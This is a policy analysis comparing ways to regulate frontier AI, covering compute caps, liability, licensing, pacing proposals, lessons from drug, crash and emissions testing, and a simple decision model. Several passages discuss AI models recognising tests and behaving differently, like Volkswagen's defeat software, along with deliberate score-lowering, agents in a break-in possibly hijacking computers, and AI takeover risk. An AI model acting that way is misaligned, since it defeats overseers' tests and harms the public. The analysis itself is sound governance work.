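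Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check that everyone complies, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The ban would last until developers could continue safely.

MIRI wants to restrict research as well because a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If developers need only a third as much training compute each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that would take nine times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in two years. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but it would eventually restrict much smaller developers. They could also try to slow the research, but ideas are much harder to track than chips.

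Using a model is getting cheaper too. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate covers the cost of running models, so it doesn't show how quickly a training cap would lose its effect. But a training cap doesn't limit use, and after two years at that rate the same budget would buy about 170 times as much work from models of the same ability.

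Some prices have fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 1/750 of the price. A model that was fairly harmless when it was expensive to run could become dangerous once an attacker can afford to run thousands of copies.

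Another kind of cap limits the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% to serve customers. Under their proposal, it might use 19% for the research and 51% for customers, so it could keep using its chips and earning money from them. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

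An auditor can count chips fairly easily, but must also find out what people use them for. Under the proposal, companies would log each job with the computing time it took, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method doesn't protect well enough against cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

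Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research, not just compute caps, needs audits like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors.

Compute caps can take effect without a capability test. But a cap treats harmless and dangerous models of the same size alike, and officials who never tested models under the cap wouldn't know when it had become too loose.

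### Liability for harm

Liability lets developers build what they like but makes them pay for any harm that results, so officials don't have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. The prospect of paying can make developers more careful beforehand. A court has to establish what the harm was, whether the model caused it and, under ordinary negligence law, whether the developer took reasonable care.

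Liability deters less when the harm exceeds the company's assets. The $100 billion company in the earlier example would lose no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one. Liability also requires courts that still function after the disaster, and in the worst scenarios they may not.

Mandatory insurance is one proposed fix. An insurer would charge risky developers more and could require precautions. But insurers, like developers, have limited assets, and none could pay $10 trillion. They also have no history of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from, so they would have to rely heavily on tests and expert judgment.

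The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the harm in a case. If a developer's conduct caused a small accident but also risked a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, the court would add an amount for that risk while the developer could still pay it.

The right amount of punitive damages depends on how often small accidents happen compared with catastrophes. In an invented example, a company worth $100 billion causes a $10 trillion catastrophe and cannot pay $9.9 trillion of the damages. If 100 small accidents happen for every catastrophe, the company would have to pay $99 billion in punitive damages for each accident, and the first would nearly bankrupt it. If 1,000 happen, the figure is $9.9 billion. Nobody knows the real ratio, and to estimate it, a court would need evidence about what the models can do.

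The Hugging Face break-in shows why punitive damages are attractive. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the economic damage was minimal, but that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary compensation would cover only the actual damage. Punitive damages could reflect some of the larger danger, though OpenAI would surely dispute how likely it was.

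Evaluations also affect ordinary negligence cases. A court could ask whether a developer ran the tests that careful developers run, and what it did with the results. A developer might avoid testing if it fears a bad result will become evidence against it, which is a reason to make tests mandatory as well.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation for AI companies. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees that it isn't, because the companies' incentives don't match the size of the danger.

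### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains a model, releases the weights or sells access. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) looks for precedents in American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and its production separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another license to operate it, and requires features that prevent accidents. Drug approval also has several stages. An AI developer might similarly need a permit to train a model and then a license to release it. It would get the training permit only if it isolated the model from outside networks and protected the weights from theft.

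A license for release usually depends on tests. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who discussed licensing in a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, wanted developers to carry out risk assessments informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A license for training can depend much less on tests, because the model doesn't exist in finished form yet. Officials could judge the developer's security, its plans and how its earlier models behaved.

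In the United States, Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a well-designed licensing law. They expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. Even if the amendment protects a model's development or output, they think a licensing system with proper procedures could survive a challenge. Congress would have to pass the law, because an agency probably couldn't claim such broad power under existing law.

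A major worry about licensing is that agencies write rules slowly. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months, so a rule that took a year to write might describe models that developers had already replaced. Congress could let an agency update its technical standards quickly, but faster procedures give companies less time to object.

Restricting research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher also consider letting the government classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Courts presume that restrictions on publication are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. MIRI's proposed limits on research could face the same presumption if they restricted what American scientists may publish.

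### Regulating companies instead of models

Licenses and training caps usually apply to one model at a time. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposed instead regulating the companies that develop frontier models. The rules would apply to companies based on something like their spending on AI research, which officials could check in their accounts. They could also cover unreleased models, trade secrets and security, and wouldn't become outdated each time developers found a way to train models with less compute.

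SB 53 partly uses revenue to determine which developers it covers. A spending or revenue threshold determines only who has to follow the rules, so lawmakers still have to decide what the rules require, and testing is likely to be one of the requirements. A small company with a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and a large one might get under it by dividing its research among subsidiaries, unless the law counts them together.

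Embedded evaluators are a voluntary form of company-level supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects, much as Gyges does, that bank supervisors, unlike embedded evaluators, are backed by government penalties. Company-level regulation could provide those penalties, but it would then face the same questions about evidence that licensing does.

### Who has to prove what

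An if-then commitment allows a developer to continue until a test shows danger, while a license can require the developer to show first that its model is safe. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models, the developer can continue under the commitment but not under such a license.

The invented biological weapons test described earlier cleared 820 of 1,000 models, including 60 that could seriously help someone build a weapon. A rule that allows release unless a test shows danger would allow all 820, including those 60. A licensing agency that wanted the chance of danger to be below 1% would allow none of them, because a cleared model still has a 7% chance of being dangerous, so it would block 760 harmless models. Reducing both kinds of error would require a better test.

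The ControlAI adviser who considers evaluations harmful argues that evaluators have shifted the burden of proof away from AI companies. Leading experts have warned that AI might cause human extinction but disagree about almost everything else, so the adviser thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue it. A commenter replied that the burden was already on the public, because companies may do anything the law doesn't forbid. That seems right. Evaluators didn't create this arrangement, although if-then commitments leave it in place.

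If nobody can yet show that a highly capable model is safe, strict licensing amounts to a ban on such models, which is roughly what MIRI wants. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, would also like an international ban, but doubts that licensing would produce one. He considers a rule requiring a company to halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Nobody knows what a convincing argument would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments. Under strong pressure to let companies continue, they would probably approve dangerous models, giving the companies "a stamp of approval."

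Westover adds that such a rule might act too late even if auditors always judged correctly, just as a driver who waits until the edge of a cliff to brake may find the brakes weaker than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never built one. But he acknowledges that demanding proof could hold companies back for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

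Under a compute cap, nobody has to prove that a particular model is safe or dangerous. But lawmakers would still have to choose the size of the cap, and a strict cap makes sense only if they already think further progress is too dangerous. Tests can help them decide whether it is. Barnett and Thiergart don't think tests can prove safety, but they write that tests "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken."

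### The turn toward slowing down

In the second half of 2026, the debate shifted from how to test models to how fast companies should build them. After the AI company employees' letter that summer, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues defined pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given place. They expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods. The public seemed receptive to slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

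By June, Amodei thought transparency laws were no longer enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted rigorous mandatory testing, as for cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted unsafe models blocked or withdrawn. In his September essay, he called for slower progress, citing the recent acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face break-in. He thought earlier calls for a slowdown had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

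In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block unacceptably risky training, internal use or release.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
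4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government paces development by blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

This plan relies heavily on evaluations. The second principle requires them, the fourth needs a way to tell which models are "significantly" more capable, and the fifth needs tests for when a model has reached a threshold. The biggest change would be in who can act on the results. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the second and fifth principles together as close to "a license to train." It reports that Amodei had also considered limits on research compute in September, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down.

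In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the first three principles and the government's power to block models, but would rather limit research compute than rely on capability thresholds. He expects that officials will have to make contested judgments about risk because the science is immature, but he prefers this to trusting companies to judge their own activities.

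Forecasts suggest that the waiting period would gain less time than Amodei hopes. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waiting 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would delay it by 37 days. Researchers would continue with their best older model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only large improvements, a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

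A 15% cap on research compute looks stronger, with an estimated delay of a year. But all these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model of AI progress, so they aren't independent. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find caps and waiting periods about equally good, slightly prefer caps, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more lasting benefits.

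Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Supporting a slower pace is much easier than defending any particular way of enforcing it. He expects governments to try anyway, and fears that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

Other critics distrust the companies calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Karpf doesn't think the industry can police itself. Amodei's later request for a government agency with the power to stop training partly answers this objection. The essay that OpenAI's leaders published on the same day doesn't answer it, because, according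 to Parekh, it calls for shared limits on AI capability but gives the government no role in enforcing them.

### Whether evaluations crowded out stronger laws

Some critics think these proposals came years late because evaluations took money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for laws. This would be true only if the donors and researchers would otherwise have worked for such laws and succeeded.

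Evaluators have attracted money, including $71 million in commitments to METR. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* lists £15 million in British grants for evaluation and alignment research and a €10 million European tender. Governments presumably wouldn't have spent that money on lobbying. Private donors could have paid for lobbying, but the totals don't show what they would have funded if evaluators hadn't asked for money.

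US lawmaking gives the critics some support. By Casper and colleagues' count, the United States had by early 2025 fully adopted almost none of the measures they proposed. In his June essay, Amodei admits that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on steps such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data about jobs. But he blames political conditions, saying most policymakers and companies wanted to leave AI alone. He has an interest in that explanation, because stricter laws would have restricted his company.

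Campaigners did get stricter bills in front of lawmakers, though, with SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. More money for advocacy might have saved these bills, but industry opposition explains SB 1047's failure at least as well as a shortage of campaigners does.

Evaluators have also supplied evidence for stricter rules. Both Amodei and Westover cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in when they argue for slowing down. PauseAI wants test results to trigger the global halt it advocates, and hopes governments will adopt common benchmarks and red lines as a step toward a treaty. By late 2026, evaluations were helping the case for structural measures more than they were displacing it. It is much harder to know whether they delayed that case in 2023 and 2024, because nobody can observe what the evaluators would have achieved as lobbyists.

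The table compares the alternatives with an evaluation trigger, such as an if-then commitment.

| Measure | What officials must measure | When it acts | Main way it fails | Need for evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Number of chips, their speed and running time | Before the model exists | Better algorithms achieve more under the same cap | None to take effect, some to update the cap |
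| Cap on research compute | What a company uses its computers for | Continuously | Companies hide or mislabel their work | None to take effect, some to set its size |
| Liability | Harm, its cause and usually the care taken | After harm, with some deterrence before | The harm exceeds what the company can pay | Useful for judging care and pricing insurance |
| License | Whether a developer has met a safety standard | Before training or release | Nobody can show safety, so the license becomes a ban or a formality | High for release, lower for training |
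| Company-level regulation | Research spending or revenue | As long as the company qualifies | Small companies with dangerous models escape | None to decide who qualifies, but often one of the duties |
| Waiting period | Which models are significantly more capable | After training, before use in research | Research continues with slightly older models | High, to decide which models must wait |
| Evaluation trigger | What the model can do | When a test shows danger | The test misses the ability or comes too late | Complete |

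## Lessons from testing drugs, vehicles and emissions

Regulators have tested drugs, cars and engines for decades and have learned how such tests fail. People who want licenses for AI models often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. US crash safety rules are looser and let car makers certify their own cars. Emissions rules are stricter, but Volkswagen evaded them for years with software that detected when a car was being tested.

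### How drug makers came to bear the burden of proof

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, companies could sell a drug without showing the government anything first. To remove it from the market, officials had to prove that its label was false and misleading. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard this was. After the government seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the law didn't cover false claims about whether a drug worked. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only if the seller intended to defraud. A former shirt salesman who promoted an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes won his case even though the government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

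A bill to overhaul the law stalled in Congress after 1933. Then, in 1937, a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug people had taken safely as a tablet, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but didn't test its toxicity, and the law didn't require it to. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, though a few simple animal tests would have shown that it was deadly.

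The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. Nobody could recover the published weights of a dangerous AI model this way, because people can keep copying them.

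In 1938, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in September 1960, the agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, asked for better evidence because Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, not necessarily because she thought it was unsafe. She later rejected a second set of studies as flawed.

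In the fall of 1961, foreign health officials linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases emerged around the world. If the law had required Kelsey to have evidence of harm to block thalidomide, she would probably have had to let it through in 1960. Her refusal didn't protect everyone, though. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that Merrell had distributed the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge, and that the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country linked to it. A rule that covers only the release of AI models leaves a similar gap, because developers can use unreleased models internally.

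The thalidomide case helped pass the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The amendments also ended the automatic approval allowed under the 1938 law, so the FDA had to actively approve a drug before a company could sell it. The June 2026 executive order on AI is closer to the 1938 law, because a developer can apparently release its model once the government's 30 days run out.

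The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only safety, and found that about a third were ineffective. Evidence of effectiveness matters for safety decisions too, because the agency can accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that prolongs lives. A dangerous capability evaluation provides evidence only about risks. An official deciding whether to approve an AI model would also need evidence of its benefits, or a fixed limit on risk that applies regardless of benefits.

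### What drug trials cost and what they miss

A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before testing it on people. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, describes the three phases of human testing. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 people and tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works and what side effects it has. Phase 3 tests effectiveness and side effects in up to 3,000 people over one to four years.

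The FDA approves a trial's design and endpoints (the outcomes that will count as success or failure) before the trial begins. This makes it much harder for a company to explain away a bad result. Luca Righetti similarly suggested that experts and officials agree in advance on which AI test results would justify action.

Drug development is slow and expensive. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate that the average new drug costs $172.7 million to develop. Only 8.5% of drugs that start laboratory testing reach the market, and the average rises to $515.8 million when it includes the cost of failures, and to $879.3 million when it also includes the cost of having money tied up for years. A few very expensive drugs raise such averages. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics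 to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* puts the average at $1.31 billion but the median at $708 million.

Regulation isn't responsible for all of this, since a careful company would run many of the trials anyway. The FDA's review is also a small part of it. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a drug takes almost ten years to get from the first laboratory work to approval, and the review accounts for about 16 months of that time and $2.6 million of the cost. The agency's reviews were once notoriously slow. In 1992, Congress began charging drug companies fees in return for faster decisions, and the fees paid for a 60% increase in reviewing staff. About half of the FDA's budget now comes from fees on the companies it regulates.

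Drug trials take years largely because researchers have to wait for patients to recover or get worse. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a ten-year process ended, but some tests can be much faster because a model can answer thousands of questions in a day. An AI regulator would have more trouble with trials that measure how much a model helps people, and with dangers that appear only after months of use.

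Even large drug trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a particular reaction, the rule of three puts its true rate below about 1 in 1,000. But if 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could have that reaction.

Trials can also miss common harms that take a long time to appear. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it. PBS (2004) reports that the evidence against the drug came from a three-year trial of whether it prevented colon growths. Patients who had taken Vioxx for 18 months had a higher risk of heart attack than those on a placebo. An FDA scientist had found similar risks by comparing Vioxx with its main competitor. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told the Senate that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, which he called an extremely conservative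 estimate.

When regulators approve drugs on early evidence, they learn more about them once the drugs are on sale. Between 2011 and 2020, the FDA gave 52 new cancer drugs "accelerated approval", which relies on encouraging signs such as shrinking tumors. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that the agency later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and that the first action came after a median of 2.2 years. Two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

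Drug companies don't always finish the studies they promise to do after a drug is approved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. The FDA has far more power over drug companies than anyone has over AI developers, so a developer's promise to keep studying a model after release deserves some skepticism.

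### Crash tests and ratings

American car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and don't need government approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars, tests them, and can order a recall if they fall short. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve each type of car before sale, and its approval is valid in every member country.

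European approval can catch a bad design before anyone drives it, but the authority examines a sample that the maker supplies, which may differ from the cars that leave the factory. Makers can also choose which national authority to apply to, so an authority that wants their business has a reason to be lenient. The American system catches faults after people have bought the cars, but its inspectors test ordinary cars from dealers, which they can get without the maker's cooperation.

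Self-certification resembles the way AI developers assess their own models under California's SB 53. The main difference is that federal car standards specify the test and the pass mark. In one frontal crash test, a score calculated from the forces on a dummy's head must not exceed 700. An inspector can repeat the test and get a result that contradicts the maker's certification. SB 53 lets developers write their own thresholds, so an inspector might have nothing definite to check.

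Crash ratings go beyond the legal minimum. They can't keep a car off the market, but buyers consider them. In the United States, many come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Insurers pay for crashes, so they benefit from accurate ratings.

In 1995, the institute began crashing cars at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that covered 40% of their width. Eventually, nearly every new car model earned the top rating, much as AI models have saturated many benchmarks. In 2012, the institute added a harder test at the same speed. Only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a driver clips a tree or a pole, so the impact largely misses the beams that absorb most of the energy in other frontal crashes. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars put through the new test earned one of the top two ratings.

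The new test struck the driver's side, and car makers often strengthened only that side. The institute then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating again. The institute published these results in 2016 and started rating the passenger's side the following year.

The tests still saved lives. The institute estimates that drivers of cars with the top rating in the 1995 test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. A carmaker that designs only for the test still has to strengthen at least part of the car, whereas an AI developer that trains its model to fail known virology questions may not have reduced the danger at all. The institute also responded well to carmakers' behavior by looking for the weaknesses its existing test encouraged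 them to leave. AI evaluators could do the same by testing abilities close to the ones on their published tests.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Nitrogen oxides, a group of gases in diesel exhaust, damage lungs and contribute to smog. To measure them, a laboratory runs a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In the United States, a company can't sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified its emissions.

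Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests by monitoring the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn in a known pattern while nobody steers. When the software detected a test, it ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Keeping the controls at full strength would have used more fuel, worn out parts sooner or made owners refill a cleaning fluid more often.

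The International Council on Clean Transportation, the nonprofit research group behind the tests that exposed this, had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who attached portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

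After independent measurements revealed the pollution, Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen did not admit what the software did until September 2015, when the EPA and California were refusing to certify its 2016 diesels until it could explain the results. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

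Most of the difference between laboratory and road results didn't depend on software like Volkswagen's. European rules let car makers test at favorable temperatures and with specially prepared cars. The test became less accurate as makers learned how to do well on it. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015.

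Since September 2017, new types of car in Europe have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in a laboratory. At first, cars on the road could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometer instead of 80. The allowance fell to about 1.5 times in 2020. That year the European Commission gained the power to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

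### How similar AI models are to Volkswagen's cars

A model that can recognize when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's software did. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote instructions for recognizing the test, and investigators could find them in the code. A model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet read its weights the way a programmer reads code. Regulators could also punish Volkswagen for deceiving them, but an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested.

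The remedy, testing on the road, is also harder to copy for AI models. A car emits nitrogen oxides whenever its engine runs, so a few hours of driving revealed what laboratory tests had missed. A model might use a dangerous ability only rarely, and the equivalent of a road test for biological weapons would be a real attack. For everyday misbehavior, such as cheating on programming tasks, evaluators can get closer to road conditions by studying records of ordinary use. They can also make tests more realistic, although a model may still detect signs of testing that the evaluators overlooked.

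Volkswagen's conduct more closely resembles that of a developer that deliberately lowers its model's score. In that case, investigators may find evidence in training data, instructions or messages between employees. Evaluators could also compare the official result with what the model does when customers use it. Once the model is public, they can do this without the developer's permission, just as the West Virginia engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars.

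### The conditions that made testing work

None of these systems met every condition for reliable testing, and the missing ones help explain their failures.

| Condition | Drugs | Crash safety | Emissions | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes, the same molecule every time | Mostly, although factory cars can differ from samples | Not when software changes the engine's behavior | No, since prompts, tools and further training change what a model can do |
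| Known harms | Mostly, but some appear only after sale | Yes | Yes | Partly for misuse, poorly for loss of control |
| Measurable endpoint | Yes, though often a substitute for survival | Yes, forces on a dummy | Yes, grams of pollutant | For narrow skills, but not for overall risk |
| Independent tester | Partly, since companies pay for trials but the FDA reviews them | Yes for ratings and government checks | Weak in Europe before 2017, stronger now | Partly, and before release only with the developer's permission |
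| Power to refuse | Yes | Before sale in Europe, by recall in the United States | Yes | Partly in the EU, improvised in the United States |
| Monitoring after sale | Yes, with gaps | Yes, through crash records and recalls | Yes, through road tests | Partly for models on a company's servers, very little for published weights |

The main obstacle to the first three conditions is scientific, and the main obstacle to the next two is political. Without waiting for better tests, a legislature could guarantee evaluators access and give an agency the power to refuse a release. Monitoring faces both obstacles, because a government can require incident reports but can't make published weights traceable.

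Carpenter and Ezell explain why the scientific conditions are much easier to meet for drugs. Researchers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. People may not have imagined all the ways an AI model could cause harm, let alone estimated how likely each one is. A drug that fails its trials also usually sits on a shelf, where it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves might steal and use an AI model that its developer had decided not to release.

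Drug regulators also rely on proxies. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on "surrogate endpoints", such as tumor growth, which researchers can measure sooner than deaths. These resemble the proxy tasks in biological weapons tests. Researchers can eventually check whether patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, but they could check the weapons tests against real outcomes only after a series of attacks.

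### Whether AI needs an FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval gate for foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on), with the burden of proof on developers. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that these models were newer than the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices and at least as complex. It thinks a good gate comes after a risk becomes identifiable but before it can spread. For most misuse, that point is just before release, since a single model may end up in thousands of products. The institute also wants outside audits, fees that pay for independent testing, and powers to withdraw a model later.

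The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow, stated uses. The AI Now Institute (2024) considers this a much bigger problem than the institute does. It thinks FDA-style approval works best for a particular application, such as a tool for diagnosing patients, because officials can check whether that tool is safe and effective. Doing the same for a foundation model may be intractable. This objection, like Gebru and Dobbe's, counts against certifying a model as safe in general. An agency could still block a model's release based on the answer to a narrower question, such as whether the model gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons.

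Carpenter and Ezell also reject simply copying the FDA. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a major history of the agency. He and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think approval is impossible for AI, and they suggest that regulators could learn enough from lighter rules, such as mandatory reporting, to make it practical later. The FDA itself started without the power to block a drug before sale.

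Carpenter and Ezell also see a weakness in learning gradually. The FDA gained its main powers after two disasters that killed or injured many people but left society able to respond. They warn that the worst AI risks may create conditions that are hard to escape, and may call for stricter rules from the start. Such rules would bring back the main drawback of strict licensing, which is that it blocks many harmless models while tests are poor.

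Strict rules in one country don't necessarily drive development to countries with weaker ones. European drug regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, but they moved toward the American standard rather than the reverse, and many observers now consider them stricter. A drug company that wants American customers has to satisfy the FDA wherever its laboratories are. The same pressure could affect AI companies that need access to a large market, but it wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights or using the model at home.

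## The disagreements that separate critics from defenders

Critics and defenders of dangerous capability evaluations often accept the same evidence but want different policies. One way to find out why is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's position. LessWrong's *Double-Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One thinks it has crocodiles and the other doesn't. If either would change their mind after learning the truth, they can check for crocodiles instead of arguing about safety. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which advises people to quantify their disagreements where they can.

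The disagreements that separate critics from defenders can be about facts, forecasts or values. Whether current tests find most of the dangerous abilities is a question of fact, though a hard one. Whether governments would adopt a compute cap is a matter of forecasting. How much economic growth to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe is a question of value, which no test result can settle.

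Values seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the failure of one. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. The guests were discussing AI risk in general rather than testing, so the shares could differ for the policies compared here.

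### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government can rely on evaluation triggers, which require safeguards or a pause when a test shows danger, or on a compute cap. The choice depends on eight quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts |
| L | Harm the catastrophe would cause |
| d | Chance that tests detect the danger in time |
| r | Chance that someone then acts on the result and prevents the harm |
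| F | Cost of the tests and triggers |
| q | Chance that governments adopt the cap |
| e | Chance that the cap, once in force, prevents the harm |
| C | Cost of the cap if governments adopt it |

Without either policy, the expected harm is p × L. Triggers prevent the share d × r of that harm, because someone has to detect the danger and then act on it. The cap prevents the share q × e. Its expected cost is q × C, since it costs nothing if governments never adopt it. The cap is therefore the better choice when:

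pL(qe − dr) > qC − F

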